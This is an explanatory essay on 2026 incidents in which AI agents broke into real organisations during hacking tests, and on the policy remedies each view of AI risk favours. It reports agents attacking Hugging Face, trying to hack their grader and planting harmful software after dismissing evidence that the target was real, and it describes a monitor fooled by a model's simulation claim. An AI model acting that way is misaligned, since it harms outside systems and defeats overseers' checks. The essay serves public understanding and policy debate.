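In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests. People with very different views of AI risk have explained these break-ins, and their explanations lead to different laws.

### The break-ins

The best known of the break-ins came in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei runs a rival company, but he says similar, less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at his own company.

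Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents. In September it added a fourth, from January, and said that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious. All four happened in exercises that ask a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's environment gave them access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's public models have.

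Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped once it realised its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it put harmful software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic found no sign in these cases that the models hid what they did, worked with other agents or had any goal beyond the task.

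### What went wrong, according to each view

McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the break-ins are mostly a containment problem, and that long-established security practice still decides how such cases turn out. LeCun made much the same complaint about leaky enclosures. If careless engineering is the problem, governments and other large buyers could refuse to buy from developers that don't meet a security standard, and courts could make developers pay for the damage they cause. People who think AI is oversold have their own reason to favor procurement standards, since a buyer who demands proof of security can also demand proof of a developer's other claims. Some of them suspect that even the developers' admissions of break-ins were advertising. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports that one analyst mocked Anthropic's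 message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3".

Anthropic's first diagnosis was close to the engineering one. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that they were attacking a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had pursued the task even when that could do harm. To test this, researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack and changed the evidence. Clearer signs that the target was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did until the evidence was unmistakable, when it stopped.

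Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened in a properly sealed environment, so both diagnoses fit its four cases. A fifth case fits the engineering diagnosis less well because no leak was involved. Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

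Another possibility is that nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do. None of Anthropic's prompts said which systems were part of the exercise, and when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. This diagnosis suits people who see AI as a normal technology, because firms already decide what each employee can access. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of Congress announced in September, would have a federal agency write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and deciding which uses are acceptable, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such rules might well have stopped Opus 4.7, but they would probably have done less about Mythos 5, which discounted evidence against going ahead.

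Critics of corporate power blame the people who left the route to the internet open and, in OpenAI's case, weren't watching. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the danger is real whether the hacks came from uncontrollable technology or "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". Either cause is a reason to worry, but the difference matters for policy. The threat of a lawsuit gives a negligent company a reason to be careful, but it does much less if the company is already trying its best and doesn't know how to control its product.

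Amodei sees the break-ins as an early loss of control. He accepts that the Hugging Face attack did little damage, but when he warns about a botnet, he assumes agents that are just as misaligned and more capable. Joe Benton left his safety job at Anthropic in September and wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). The policies that follow from this view are a slowdown, a pause or a treaty.

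The table shows what each of the seven views implies about the break-ins and how each view's remedy looks to someone who fears something else.

| View | What the break-ins reveal | Policy | What others fear from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype and correction | Shoddy products, perhaps publicised for effect | Procurement standards, proof of sellers' claims | Paperwork that only large firms can afford |
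| Normal technology | Agents without clear permissions, and targets with weak defences | Resilience, rules for each industry | Defences that arrive after the danger does |
| Controllable and worth hastening | Faults that engineers find and fix by using AI | Faster deployment, starting with defenders | The same abilities in attackers' hands |
| Present harms and corporate power | Companies that put others at risk and seldom pay for it | Liability, outside inspection | Slower progress on cures |
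| Economic upheaval | Agents that can work for more than a day without supervision | Income support, taxes on AI | Less investment, and a state that depends on AI profits |
| Misuse and concentrated power | A weapon for whoever commands the agents | Limits on access, several suppliers, checks by courts and legislatures | Too few people with access, or too many |
| Misaligned superintelligence | An early loss of control | A slowdown, pause or treaty | Lost benefits, and the surveillance needed to enforce it |

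### Measures that several views support

Outside checks on AI companies have the widest support. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page White House accord on "super intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

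*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports Congressman Sam Liccardo's view that disclosure and outside audits appeal to both the large developers and the safety advocates. Some opponents of stricter rules want them too. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity supports placing outside evaluators inside the largest companies, public reports of worrying incidents, and audits of safety practices. These people can support the same audits even though they want them for different reasons.

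Audits also attract support because they require so little, and their record is poor. Anthropic says its own pre-release checks didn't reveal how badly misaligned Mythos 5 was. One kind of automated monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. An outside auditor might be more sceptical than the company, but would use much the same tools.

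Resilience has nearly as many supporters. In June, Anthropic proposed rules that combine duties for developers with investment in society's ability to withstand biological attacks and cyberattacks, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains. A power company that repairs its software is harder to attack, whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or another company's runaway agent. OpenAI uses Greg Brockman's phrase "defenders window" for the limited time in which defenders can use the best AI to strengthen critical systems before attackers have anything similar. Accelerationists can support using this window because it gives a reason to deploy AI sooner, and people who fear misuse can support it if defenders do get the best AI first.

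### When one view's remedy is another's danger

Limits on who may build powerful AI also determine who has it. The rules Anthropic proposed in June would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would exempt small firms, which answers part of Andreessen's complaint about bootleggers. But Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance.

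In September Amodei went further and asked for waivers from antitrust law, so that American AI companies could agree on safety standards and on how fast to go. Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from making such deals. Someone who fears extinction would see the race between companies as the danger and an agreement as a way to end it. A critic of corporate power would see a cartel, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies". If a court or agency had to approve and publish each agreement, it would be harder for the companies to fix prices in the name of safety, but the agreement would still favour the leading firms.

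A ban raises a different fear, that enforcing it would require the kind of surveillance a would-be dictator needs. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, wrote that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Inspectors could watch large data centres instead of people, which would be much less intrusive, but this would work only as long as dangerous models need large data centres.

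Even income support can conflict with caution. OpenAI's April 2026 plan included taxes on robots and a public fund that would give every American a direct financial stake in AI, according to Brave New Coin. The fund would spread the gains to people who own little, but a slowdown in AI would then cost every voter money.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

People who restrict AI may find that there was no danger, and people who don't may find that there was. Suppose that a needless restriction costs C, a needed one averts a loss of L, and p is the probability that the danger is real. Restriction is then the better choice on average if

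p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

Suppose, using invented figures, that C is 1 and L is 99, so the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. Someone who thinks there is a 3% chance that the danger is real should want the restriction, and someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should oppose it. Two people whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten can therefore agree on the policy, if both estimates are above the threshold.

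Every input to the formula is a guess, so the threshold is too. If C is 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 9%. People who expect AI to cure major diseases soon will put C high, and in Jones's model much depends on whether AI lengthens lives. But counting all future generations can make L so large that the threshold falls almost to zero, and following the formula then means restricting nearly anything that someone can imagine going wrong.

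An audit that costs a tenth as much as a ban and averts a tenth as much loss has the same threshold, since 0.1/(0.1 + 9.9) is also 1%. Audits are a better bargain because they also help with ordinary accidents, not because they cost less.

The restriction might also create a danger of its own. Careful companies might stop while careless ones continue, or one government might end up with the only powerful AI. If restriction adds a probability r of an equally bad loss, whether or not the original danger was real, the condition with the same figures becomes

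99p > (1 − p) + 99r, or p > 0.01 + 0.99r

If a restriction adds two percentage points of risk, the threshold rises from 1% to about 3%. If it adds as much risk as it removes, it is never worth having. Much of the argument about a pause is about r, the risk that the pause itself would add. Amodei thinks r is large for a halt by democracies alone, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

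The calculation also treats the choice as all or nothing. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes the same dilemma, where early rules may be badly designed and obstruct progress, while late ones may allow a high level of risk. He proposes that companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them. Many of these are if-then commitments, where a company promises to strengthen safeguards or halt if its models reach a given level of danger. A conditional rule wastes less if the danger never appears, but it works only if tests detect when the condition is met.

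### Two companies' plans to slow down

Fortune (2026) reported that by late July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. Amodei was among them, and on 12 September he went further and called for a slowdown, citing the Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI was now improving AI. The first step of his plan is to give outside evaluators the same access to each company that an employee has, which Anthropic adopted at once. The second is an agreement among companies in democratic countries, and the third is talks with authoritarian governments.

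Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. He writes that studying the alignment of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, since today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. This partly concedes LeCun's point that nobody can make a turbojet safe before it exists. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei. Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

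At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law under which companies would have to assess risks before training or using an advanced model, independent testers would examine it, and the government could block it. Its most unusual rule would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Ten rounds of self-improvement would then take at least 20 months, however fast the AI worked. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait of its own, at which ten rounds could take 20 weeks. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

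Amodei still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this position requires Amodei to believe that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, a belief he asserts more than he argues for. Hyperdimensional, by contrast, objects to rules against using AI in AI research. Companies rely on AI to watch their agents, find security holes and study alignment, so a broad ban would slow safety work too. The newsletter does support laws against letting AI develop its successors without real human control. A waiting period is a middle option, because people could use the time to examine the new model and could use AI to help.

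Altman and Brockman published their own plan, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were too far beyond their understanding, so their worry is closer to gradual loss of influence than to a machine revolt. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

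Their main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a one in ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Some people, including Pinker, Narayanan and Kapoor, deny that intelligence lies on a single scale, which gives them reason to doubt that any one number can mark where danger begins. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

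The plan leaves out where the first limit would be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that ignored it. It relies on agreement among the companies, whereas Amodei wants a law. A critic of corporate power would care more about that difference than about any detail of the yardstick.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December to regulate the most advanced AI models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones.

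Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least. It sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves checking to independent organisations. People who see AI as a normal technology would therefore find it the easiest to accept. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Such licensing is a form of nonproliferation, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

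The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, combines remedies from several views. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do something unintended to a third party, a description that fits the Hugging Face break-in fairly well. Officials could also cap how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

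None of the three would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how developers build models, so people who want a single, light set of national rules are further from getting it than they were in the summer.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their summary defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities, or that has enough power to dominate people. The word "match" would extend the ban to strong AGI, well beyond what its name suggests.

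The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, after the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher.
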